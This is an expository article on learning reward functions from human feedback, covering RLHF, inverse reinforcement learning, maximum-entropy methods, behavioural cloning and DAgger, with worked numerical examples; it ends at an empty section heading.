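# Learning Reward Functions from Human Feedback, and When to Use Reinforcement Learning

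## Rewards, policies and the methods that compete with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, receives a numerical reward after each action and is trained to collect more reward on average. Researchers have used it to build programs that play backgammon and Go at or above the level of the best human players, and companies use it to train language models. In a board game, the score comes from the rules. For most other tasks, someone has to provide the reward, and often no one can write a formula for it. For example, there is no formula for how good a summary is or how considerately a robot moved around a kitchen. One approach is to learn the reward function from people, by watching what they do or by asking them to judge what the agent did.

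Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, split this work into a "What?", inferring from human evidence a reward function that captures what people want, and a "How?", finding behaviour that scores well under it. The two are easily confused because the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does both: it fits a model of human judgements and then trains an agent against that model. But an engineer can also use the human evidence to train behaviour without fitting a separate reward, or learn a reward and use it without reinforcement learning, so the reasons for learning a reward don't by themselves justify reinforcement learning.

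### The decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it by six things: a set of states; a set of actions; a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action; a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s; a distribution over starting states; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state can include the whole history, so this condition is less restrictive than it sounds. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) treats language models this way. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the transition involves no chance because the model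 just appends the token.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it from start to finish produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode has no fixed end, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The same policy can give a different return on every run, so the objective is the expected return, J(π) = E[G], averaged over the starting state, the policy's random choices and the randomness of the environment.

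Take a robot that carries a parcel through an office building. Its first action is to roll down the corridor or to take the lift. The corridor drains the battery (a reward of −1) and always leads to the front desk. The lift costs nothing, but it reaches the recipient's floor only 40% of the time and otherwise stops in the basement. The second action, in every case, is to hand the parcel to whoever is there, for a reward of 10 from the recipient, 6 at the front desk and 1 in the basement. With γ = 0.9, the two policies come out as follows:

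- Corridor: −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4
- Lift: 0.4 × (0.9 × 10) + 0.6 × (0.9 × 1) = 3.6 + 0.54 = 4.14

The corridor policy is slightly better. If the lift worked half the time, the lift policy would be worth 4.95 and would be the better choice. The highest single return, 9, comes from the worse policy when the lift happens to work, which causes problems later for methods that imitate good outcomes.

Three more quantities recur throughout the subject. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average. If the robot tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between the corridor and the lift, V is 4.27. The corridor has a Q-value of 4.4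 and an advantage of +0.13, while the lift has a Q-value of 4.14 and an advantage of −0.13. An algorithm that makes positive-advantage actions more likely would make the robot choose the corridor more often.

This calculation relied on knowing the 40% figure. When all the transition probabilities are known and there are few states, dynamic programming (working backwards from the last step) finds the best policy without any trials. Reinforcement learning is for cases where the agent has to learn by riding the lift many times. Some algorithms adjust the policy directly to increase expected return. Others estimate Q-values and take the action with the highest one, or estimate the transition probabilities and use them to plan. Actor-critic methods train a policy and a value estimate together.

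### Instruction and evaluation

*Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, a 2004 book chapter by Barto and Dietterich, distinguishes the two kinds of learning by their feedback. In supervised learning, a teacher pairs each training input with the right output. In reinforcement learning, the environment only evaluates what the learner does. The chapter compares this to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. The signal bar shows how good the current spot is, but not where the best spot is or which way to walk.

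The learner has to explore, because it can only tell which of two spots is better by visiting both. Barto and Dietterich contrast this with looking up a name in a telephone directory, where the reader recognises the right entry on sight and can stop. Exploring means giving up some reward in the meantime, so every reinforcement learner has to balance what it might discover against what it already knows how to get. Where the learner goes also determines what data it collects.

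The aims also differ, because supervised learning is meant to predict well across all likely inputs, whereas the person with the phone wants one good spot. Barto and Dietterich point out that a poor approximation to the reward can therefore still be very useful, as long as it peaks in the right place. Suppose three spots have true rewards of 2, 5 and 9. An approximation of 0, 1 and 2 is wrong about all three but still picks the best spot, while one of 2, 9.5 and 9 is right about two of them but picks the wrong spot. Average accuracy is therefore not a safe guide to what happens when an agent maximises a learned reward.

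The kind of information people can give depends on the task. Almost anyone can read handwriting or steer a car, but almost no one can say how, so it is natural to collect examples. Few people can play master-level chess, but many can tell who won, so they can judge outcomes instead of giving examples. Leike and colleagues base their programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede that a bare answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard to check as to find, though the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation. People who judge only outcomes also leave credit assignment, such as working out which of forty moves lost a game, to the learning algorithm. A teacher would have to solve that problem to name the right move each time.

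### Where the reward comes from

The most obvious way to get a reward function is to have an engineer write one. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walking figure whose hand-written reward adds a bonus for staying up to a bonus for moving forward, and subtracts a penalty for effort. None of these terms measures walking itself. A figure that stands still gets the full bonus for staying up and almost no penalty, so whether walking earns more than standing depends on the weights, which the engineer has to set by trial and error. Rewarding only complete success avoids this tuning, but then the agent learns nothing until it first succeeds by accident. Adding rewards for intermediate progress helps with that, but it rewards things that usually accompany success and are worth nothing in themselves, which is one cause of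 reward hacking.

Having a person type in a reward after every action is impractical, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, because it takes too much labour, the agent has to wait for each answer, and people are bad at giving numbers consistently. People can give less direct feedback instead.

| Feedback | What the person supplies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A performance of the task | Needs someone who can do it well, and the learner struggles to do better than they did |
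| Rating | A score or a good/bad label for one piece of behaviour | No fixed yardstick, so scores drift |
| Comparison | A choice of the better of two or more behaviours | Little information per answer, and the behaviours have to be comparable |
| Correction | A takeover while the agent acts, or a repaired version afterwards | Needs attention and some skill at the task |
| Described goal | An end state, or a description of one | A bare test of success treats all failures alike |

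People can also rank a whole set of behaviours or say in words what was wrong, and many comparison schemes let them answer that two options are equally good. Yu and colleagues describe systems in which a language model, rather than a person, supplies the comparisons or writes the reward function itself.

Jeon and colleagues, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), unify much of this by treating each piece of feedback as a choice. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have performed. Switching a robot off is a choice between letting it carry on and having it stand still from that moment. In their model, a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), so better options are more likely but mistakes happen, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. If carrying on would earn −2,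 standing still would earn 0, and β is 1, the person switches the robot off with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. A learner that sees the person do this can therefore take it as evidence that carrying on has a lower reward than standing still. This inference depends on how accurately the model describes the person, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that it can fail because people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

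### Turning feedback into behaviour

Keeping the reward separate from the policy has practical advantages. Reinforcement learning may need far more trials than people could watch, and a learned reward model can score the rest. Engineers can also test the reward model by itself, and later switch to a stronger agent without collecting the human feedback again. But the reward model is trained to predict human judgements, while the agent uses it to search for high scores. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can produce poor policies.

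Several methods can be used instead of reinforcement learning to produce good behaviour. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to copy the actions in a set of demonstrations, and needs no reward. Planning computes good actions from known transition probabilities, as in the parcel example. Success conditioning, also known by names such as rejection sampling with fine-tuning, trains a policy to imitate only the trajectories that succeeded. Russo writes the result as π₊(a | s) = P(a | s, success), the probability that the old policy took action a in state s given that the episode succeeded. When outcomes are random, some of those successes are due to luck. Best-of-n sampling draws several answers from an unchanged policy, scores each with a reward model and returns the top one. If each answer has a 30% chance of being good and the reward model never errs, drawing four raises the chance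 of returning a good answer to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, but requires four times as much sampling for every question. Direct training on preferences adjusts the policy to favour the answers people chose over the ones they rejected, without a separate reward model. Its best-known form is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

These methods also differ in where their data come from. Online training uses fresh samples from the current policy, and offline training uses a fixed dataset. Barto and Dietterich show why this matters with a program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver. A good driver keeps the right wheels on the road, so the recordings contain no examples of them off it, and one steering error puts the program in a situation its data never covered. An agent that learns online leaves the road, is penalized and learns to stay away from the edge. This is a strong argument for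 online training in a simulator, but a weaker one on a real motorway, where leaving the road is dangerous.

An on-policy algorithm trains only on samples from the current policy, while an off-policy algorithm can also reuse old samples. Off-policy learning is easily confused with offline learning, but an off-policy learner may still collect new experience, while an offline learner by definition does not.

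Learning from human feedback involves two streams of data, the policy's answers and the human judgements, and one can be online while the other is not. A developer may collect comparisons once, fit a reward model, freeze it, and then train a policy online against it, using new answers at every step but no new judgements. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score text that is less and less like anything people judged. This is a main reason for keeping the policy near its starting point, the reference policy.

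Kullback-Leibler divergence is the usual measure of how far a policy has moved. For two outcomes, with probabilities p₁ and p₂ under the new policy and q₁ and q₂ under the reference, it is

KL(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂)

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If the new policy's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, its divergence from the reference is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.02. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37. The second shift in probability is four times as large as the first, but its divergence is about eighteen times as large.

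A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this number from the reward. By setting the multiple, the developer decides how far to trust the reward model. If the first answer earns 1, the second earns 0 and the multiple is 1, the small move scores 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.58 and the large one scores 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53, so the small move is better. With a multiple of 0.1, the scores are about 0.60 and 0.86, so the large move is better.

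The order of the two policies matters because the divergence is not symmetric. The penalty in language-model training normally puts the new policy first, as here. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, limits the divergence with the old policy first. Russo explains that this order penalises the new policy for dropping actions that the old one took. If the new policy drops the second answer in the two-answer example, the divergence is ln 2 (about 0.69) with the new policy first and infinite with the old policy first.

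## 1998 to 2010: inferring a reward from expert behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. Control theorists and economists worked on versions of this problem before it had that name.

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman took a fixed rule for steering a linear system and asked which quadratic costs, if any, would make that rule the best one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the control-theory branch of the subject to this work. Rust had helped found the economic branch in 1987 with a study of the manager of bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, who decided each month which engines to replace. A new engine is expensive, but a worn one costs more to run and may break down on the road. Rust used about ten years of records to estimate how the manager weighed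 these costs.

An agent that simply maximises expected return makes the same choice whenever it is in the same state, and real records never look like that. Rust's solution, which extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choices, was to suppose that the manager also saw things the economist did not. Each action's reward gets a private random shock. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with spread σ, the probability of each action is

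P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

This is the logit, or softmax, rule. It has the same form as Jeon and colleagues' model of human feedback, with Q-values in place of rewards and 1/σ in place of β.

Economists wanted the reward because it lets them predict behaviour under conditions no one has observed. Denmark, for example, had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences and then simulated the car market at other tax rates.

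The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998. One motive was scientific, since researchers who used reinforcement learning to model animals were assuming the animal's reward instead of measuring it. A foraging bee may weigh nectar against distance, wind and predators, and no one knows the weights in advance. The other motive was to build machines that do what an expert does. Russell also expected a reward to carry over to new situations better than a policy would. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that a second agent with the same environment and goals can use a learned reward unchanged, and an agent that faces a few extra states can still start from it.

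### The condition for an expert to be optimal

Andrew Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. In the simplest case, there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy. We can relabel the actions so that the expert chooses a₁ in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, and P_a the matrix under some other action a.

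The derivation, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in lecture slides, has two steps. The value of each state under the expert's policy is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The expert is optimal if no other action leads to a better next state on average, which means P₁V ≥ P_aV in every state. Putting the two together gives

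(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Suppose a robot can go to the kitchen or the hall from wherever it is, and an expert always sends it to the kitchen. The condition then reduces to R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, and so do 100 and −3. Setting both rewards to 0 also satisfies it. In fact, an all-zero reward satisfies the condition for any expert in any environment, because both sides of the inequality are then zero and every policy is optimal.

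Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing among the solutions. They looked for a reward under which the expert's action beats the best alternative by as much as possible, added up over all states. They also capped the size of each reward and subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes as a preference for simpler rewards. All of this can go into a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. In the robot example, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the program maximises

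2 × (R(kitchen) − R(hall)) − λ × (|R(kitchen)| + |R(hall)|)

The inferred reward is 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the hall when λ is below 2, and zero for both when λ is above 2. The expert's behaviour does not determine λ or show that the gap should be large, and many other rewards explain the same behaviour equally well.

The same paper gives two more algorithms, one for large state spaces, where the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features, and one for experts known only from sample trajectories. But the inequality does not allow for mistakes by the expert. If the robot's expert went back and forth between the two rooms, that behaviour could be optimal only if the rooms had equal rewards, so a person who usually preferred the kitchen but sometimes wandered out would appear to have no preference.

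### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to guarantee an apprentice's performance without necessarily recovering the expert's exact reward. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The designer chooses the features, each with a value between 0 and 1, but does not know the weights. In driving, the features might indicate whether the car is in the right lane and whether it has just hit something.

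The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected return of any policy is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return whatever the weights are. If they are only close, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the difference:

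|w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖

Here ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1, so ‖w‖ is at most 1 and the loss is at most the distance between the two sets of feature expectations. Suppose the expert's feature expectations are 6 for the right lane and 0 for collisions, and the learner's are 5.7 and 0.4. The distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the loss is at most 0.5. If the true weights are 0.5 and −0.5, the expert earns 3.0 and the learner 2.65, a loss of 0.35.

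To get close to the expert, the algorithm alternates between guessing weights and finding the best policy for them:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

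When the algorithm stops, for any allowed weights, at least one policy on the list scores no more than ε below the expert. A person can then pick a good policy from the list, or the learner can choose one at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng stress that the weights from step 2 need not match the expert's, because the guarantee depends only on matching features. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error.

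They also proved that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. With k features, (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. For ten features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 12,000 demonstrations, but their experiments needed far fewer.

One experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, split into 64 square regions, a few of which contained rewards. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. Three rules for copying the expert's actions needed far more demonstrations, and two of them never reached the expert's level. But these rules were crude. One acted at random in any cell the expert had not visited in the demonstrations, and the other two used the same action probabilities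 throughout a region.

In the other experiment, one of the authors drove a simulated car on a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The car was faster than all the other cars, so avoiding them sometimes meant leaving the road. The table gives the collision results, where 1 would mean being in a collision all the time.

| Driving style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
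|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | +0.009 |

The learned collision weights are negative for the drivers who avoided cars, positive for those who aimed at them, and close to zero for the driver who ignored them, even though that driver hit cars as often as one of the aggressive ones. The learned policies matched the demonstrators less closely on other features. In the second style, for example, the policy spent 58% of its time in the right lane and the demonstrator 47%. Abbeel and Ng chose each policy by inspection after 30 rounds. They had no true reward to score the policies against, so they could only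 report that every style looked right.

Abbeel, Coates, Quigley and Ng then worked with a real radio-controlled helicopter in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2007). They used a pilot's flights to fit a model of how the helicopter moves and to choose the weights for a reward with 24 features, such as squared errors in position and squared control movements. The inverse reinforcement learning algorithm often produced weights that were unsafe to fly, so the team adjusted by hand the weights on the features where the controller differed most from the pilot. The helicopter completed four manoeuvres that no autonomous helicopter had done before: a forward flip and a sideways roll, both at low speed, and two kinds of funnel, a fast sideways circle with the nose or tail pointing inwards. This is good evidence for comparing a controller's features with an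 expert's, but not for letting the algorithm choose the weights.

In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (2008), Coates, Abbeel and Ng inferred a target path instead of reward weights. They treated a helicopter pilot's several imperfect flights of the same manoeuvre as noisy versions of an intended path, estimated that path and built a controller to follow it. The helicopter flew the first autonomous loops and performed better than the pilot had in the demonstrations.

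### Probability in place of margins

According to Rawat and Rust, Brian Ziebart and colleagues criticised margin methods for requiring one reward under which the expert clearly beats every alternative, even though real demonstrations contain mistakes and the features always leave out something the expert cared about. A probabilistic model can treat an odd choice as unlikely without ruling it out.

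Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each possible reward function a starting probability and update it after each action the expert takes. They assume that the expert picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. Suppose two candidates for the robot's reward are equally likely at first, one making the kitchen worth 2 more than the hall and the other making it worth 2 less. Each trip to the kitchen multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by e², or about 7.4, and each trip to the hall divides them by the same number. After three trips to the kitchen and one to the hall, the first candidate has a probability of 98%. The resulting distribution over rewards also shows how uncertain the learner still is.

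Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) returned to feature matching in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many distributions over paths match the expert's average features, and some of them favour particular paths for no reason in the data. They therefore chose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), where ζ is a path. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this distribution favours some paths over others only as much as matching the features requires.

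To find it, maximise the entropy subject to two constraints: the probabilities must add up to 1, and the average feature counts Σ P(ζ)f(ζ) must equal the expert's average, f̃. Give the feature constraint a vector of multipliers θ and the other constraint a multiplier η. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + η = 0

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

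where Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. The multipliers act as reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e times as likely.

It remains to find the weights. The average log-probability of the demonstrated paths is L(θ) = θ · f̃ − ln Z(θ). The derivative of ln Z(θ) is the model's own average feature count, so

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ)f(ζ)

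This gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If the expert makes fewer left turns than the model, the weight on left turns goes down. Suppose two routes to work differ only in that one has a left turn, and a driver takes that route on a quarter of days. At θ = 0 the model takes it half the time, so the gradient is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The weight falls until the model also takes it a quarter of the time, at θ = ln(1/3), or about −1.1. When outcomes involve no chance, every local maximum of L is a global maximum. There, the model's feature counts match the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

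A road network has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all paths from each state to the destination. The ratios of these sums give the action probabilities, which a forward pass then uses to compute the expected number of visits to each state.

Summing over whole paths also avoids a flaw in choosing action by action, which can give equally good routes unequal probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. Their model gives each route a third of the probability. A model that exponentiates the value of the best continuation, as Ramachandran and Amir's does, splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route that shares no road gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

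### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks, the drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. The researchers split the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, circular or noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. The road map had more than 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They assumed all drivers shared one set of weights, whatever their destination.

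Each model received the start and end of a test trip and predicted the route. The table shows how much of the distance matched the driver's route, and the share of trips where at least 90% matched.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action by action, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
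| Action by action, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model's lead was statistically significant on both measures, but it was only about one percentage point of distance over the next best model. The action-by-action models achieved most of the same improvement over the fastest route, while maximum margin achieved less than half of it. The maximum-entropy model had a clearer advantage in the probabilities it gave to whole routes, with an average log-probability of −6.85 against −7.91 for the action-by-action model. If these are natural logarithms, it gave a typical route nearly three times the probability. Accurate probabilities are useful when the destination is unknown. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), used the same drivers' records to infer where a driver was going from the part of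 the route already driven.

### Lucky paths

In the taxi study, each path depended only on the driver's choices, because a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. For environments where chance also affects the path, Ziebart and colleagues weighted each path by its exponentiated reward times the probability of its random outcomes. They presented this as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour.

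Where chance matters more, it can go badly wrong. Suppose action A always pays 1, while action B pays 3 or −3 with equal chance. B pays 0 on average, so A is better. Path weighting gives

- A: e¹ ≈ 2.72
- B: 0.5 × e³ + 0.5 × e⁻³ ≈ 10.07

and B gets 10.07 / 12.79, or about 79% of the probability. Exponentiating the mean rewards instead gives e¹ for A and e⁰ = 1 for B, so A gets about 73%. The exponential makes a win of 3 count about 400 times as much as a loss of 3. In the path-weighted distribution, B wins more than 99% of the times it is chosen, as if the agent could influence the coin. Ziebart and colleagues' more exact formula, which is usually too hard to compute, gives B about 45%, because it averages over agents who already know how the coin will land.

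The same thing happens to the parcel robot that chose between a corridor and an unreliable lift. The corridor has the higher expected return, 4.4 against 4.14, but path weighting gives the lift a probability of about 98% because the lift has a 40% chance of a return of 9.

This also distorts what a learner infers. Suppose an expert takes A 73% of the time and a learner uses path weighting with the payoff as its only feature. Whatever weight the learner puts on the payoff, its model gives A a probability of at most about 51%. A small weight leaves the two actions almost equally likely, and a large one favours the paths where B wins.

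Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by changing which entropy they maximised. The entropy of whole paths includes the randomness of the environment, which Rawat and Rust identify as the source of the bias towards risk. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, each made with the information available at the time:

H = E[−Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Maximising this while matching the expert's discounted feature counts leads to a softmax policy, π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with

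Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

where s′ is the next state. The important change is that the average over next states now comes before the exponential. Path weighting would in effect replace E[V(s′)] with ln E[exp(V(s′))], which is never smaller and is larger whenever the outcomes differ in value. In the example it values B at ln 10.07, or 2.31, when its mean is 0. With causal entropy B is worth 0, and A gets its 73%. The gradient is still the expert's feature counts minus the model's.

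If actions have deterministic outcomes, the two methods agree, so the correction does not affect the taxi results. It also makes no difference for a language model whose only transitions add the next token.

Both versions have to solve the model again every time the weights change. Rawat and Rust note that, in their classic form, they also need a list of all the states and the transition probabilities between them. The grid and taxi studies involved no trial and error because the researchers knew how the environment worked and could find good behaviour by planning once they had a reward.

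### Economists' shocks and randomised choices

With σ = 1, the causal-entropy policy is the same as the logit rule that Rust used for bus engines. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that an agent maximising reward plus private, mean-zero Gumbel shocks has the same Q-values and action probabilities as one maximising reward plus the entropy of its own policy. Data on their states and actions therefore cannot distinguish the two agents. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, show that the "recursive logit" model transport researchers use for route choice has the same equations. They warn, however, that a reward that reproduces today's routes may not predict how drivers will respond to a new toll or a closed road.

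Which explanation is correct does matter for a machine that acts on the inferred reward. Suppose the Madison manager replaced an engine with low mileage. If a mechanic had heard it knocking but the records did not mention this, replacing it was right. If the manager had misread the mileage, it was a mistake. A machine that maximised the inferred reward using only the recorded mileage would keep the engine in both cases. It would avoid the manager's mistakes but lose the benefit of what the mechanic knew.

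## 2010 onwards: when inferring the goal beats copying the actions

The taxi and helicopter researchers inferred something about an expert's goal and then computed behaviour from it. If the aim is only to do what the expert does, behavioural cloning is more direct and needs neither a model of the environment nor trial and error. The main argument against it is about what happens after the copy makes a mistake.

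An early example is ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau described in 1989 and used at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a van from camera images. Like Barto and Dietterich's driving program, a network trained only on recordings of good driving has hardly any examples of steering back from the edge, so a small drift can grow. Pomerleau later worked around this by shifting the recorded images sideways and labelling each with the steering that would bring the van back. This works for lanes because the right correction is obvious, which it isn't in most tasks.

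### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the copy's actions differ from the expert's at an average rate e in the states the expert visits. The copy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²e.

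With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. Suppose one mistake puts the van in a ditch, which adds a loss of 1 for that step and every later one. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, and the expected loss is about 4.9. In the worst case, all the mistakes happen on the first step. An average rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then means the first step goes wrong 10% of the time, and each failure adds a loss of 100, so the expected loss is exactly 10. Doubling the length of the task raises the bound to 40.

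The bound is much lower for a learner that agrees with the expert on the states it reaches itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra cost is at most uTe, where e is the error rate on those states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each of the T replacements adds at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step.

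If a wrong action sets the learner back one step, the bound in the example is 0.1, and if it takes five steps to recover, the bound is 0.5. But if no one can recover from a wrong action, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again. The comparison also assumes that e is equally small in both cases, but a learner may find it harder to predict the expert in the unusual situations its own mistakes lead to.

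### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples from the expert:

1. Record the expert and train a policy to copy the recordings.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain and return to step 2.

DAgger returns the policy that performed best in validation. The expert can take some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with irrelevant states. DAgger uses no reward, but the expert has to remain available throughout training.

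One test was a racing game on a track floating in space, where the learner steered from a small image of the screen. Ross and colleagues found that ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. After five training rounds of about 1,000 examples each, DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 rounds it never did. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings didn't show how to get unstuck.

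The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program identified each letter using its guess at the previous one. Cloning, which always trained with the correct previous letter, got 83.6% of letters right, and DAgger got 85.5%. A wrong guess in this task affects only a small part of the next input.

### When cloning escapes the bound

The T²e bound takes the error rate e as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead analyzes how much a learner loses after training on a given number of demonstrations. The product Te is roughly the chance that the copy makes any mistake during an episode. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, this chance depends on the number of demonstrations and not on their length. If Te stays at 0.1 while T rises from 100 to 1,000, the worst-case loss rises from 10 to 100, whereas it would rise from 10 to 1,000 if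 e stayed at 0.001.

The conditions are fairly strict. Training has to maximise the log-probability of the expert's actions instead of just minimising the number of mistakes. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy and must use one network for all time steps. The expert must always take the same action in the same state. If the total reward is also capped, for instance because only final success counts, the loss doesn't grow with task length at all. Foster and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, asking the expert for corrections cannot improve on this. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth is again unavoidable in the worst case.

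In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not increase the share of possible reward that the cloned policy lost. The racing game probably does not meet the conditions, because its learner could only add up weighted pixel colours, and a human is unlikely to steer by such a rule. Compounding error is therefore a risk of cloning with limited models or inconsistent experts, but not every cloned policy suffers from it.

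### Learning to be indistinguishable from the expert

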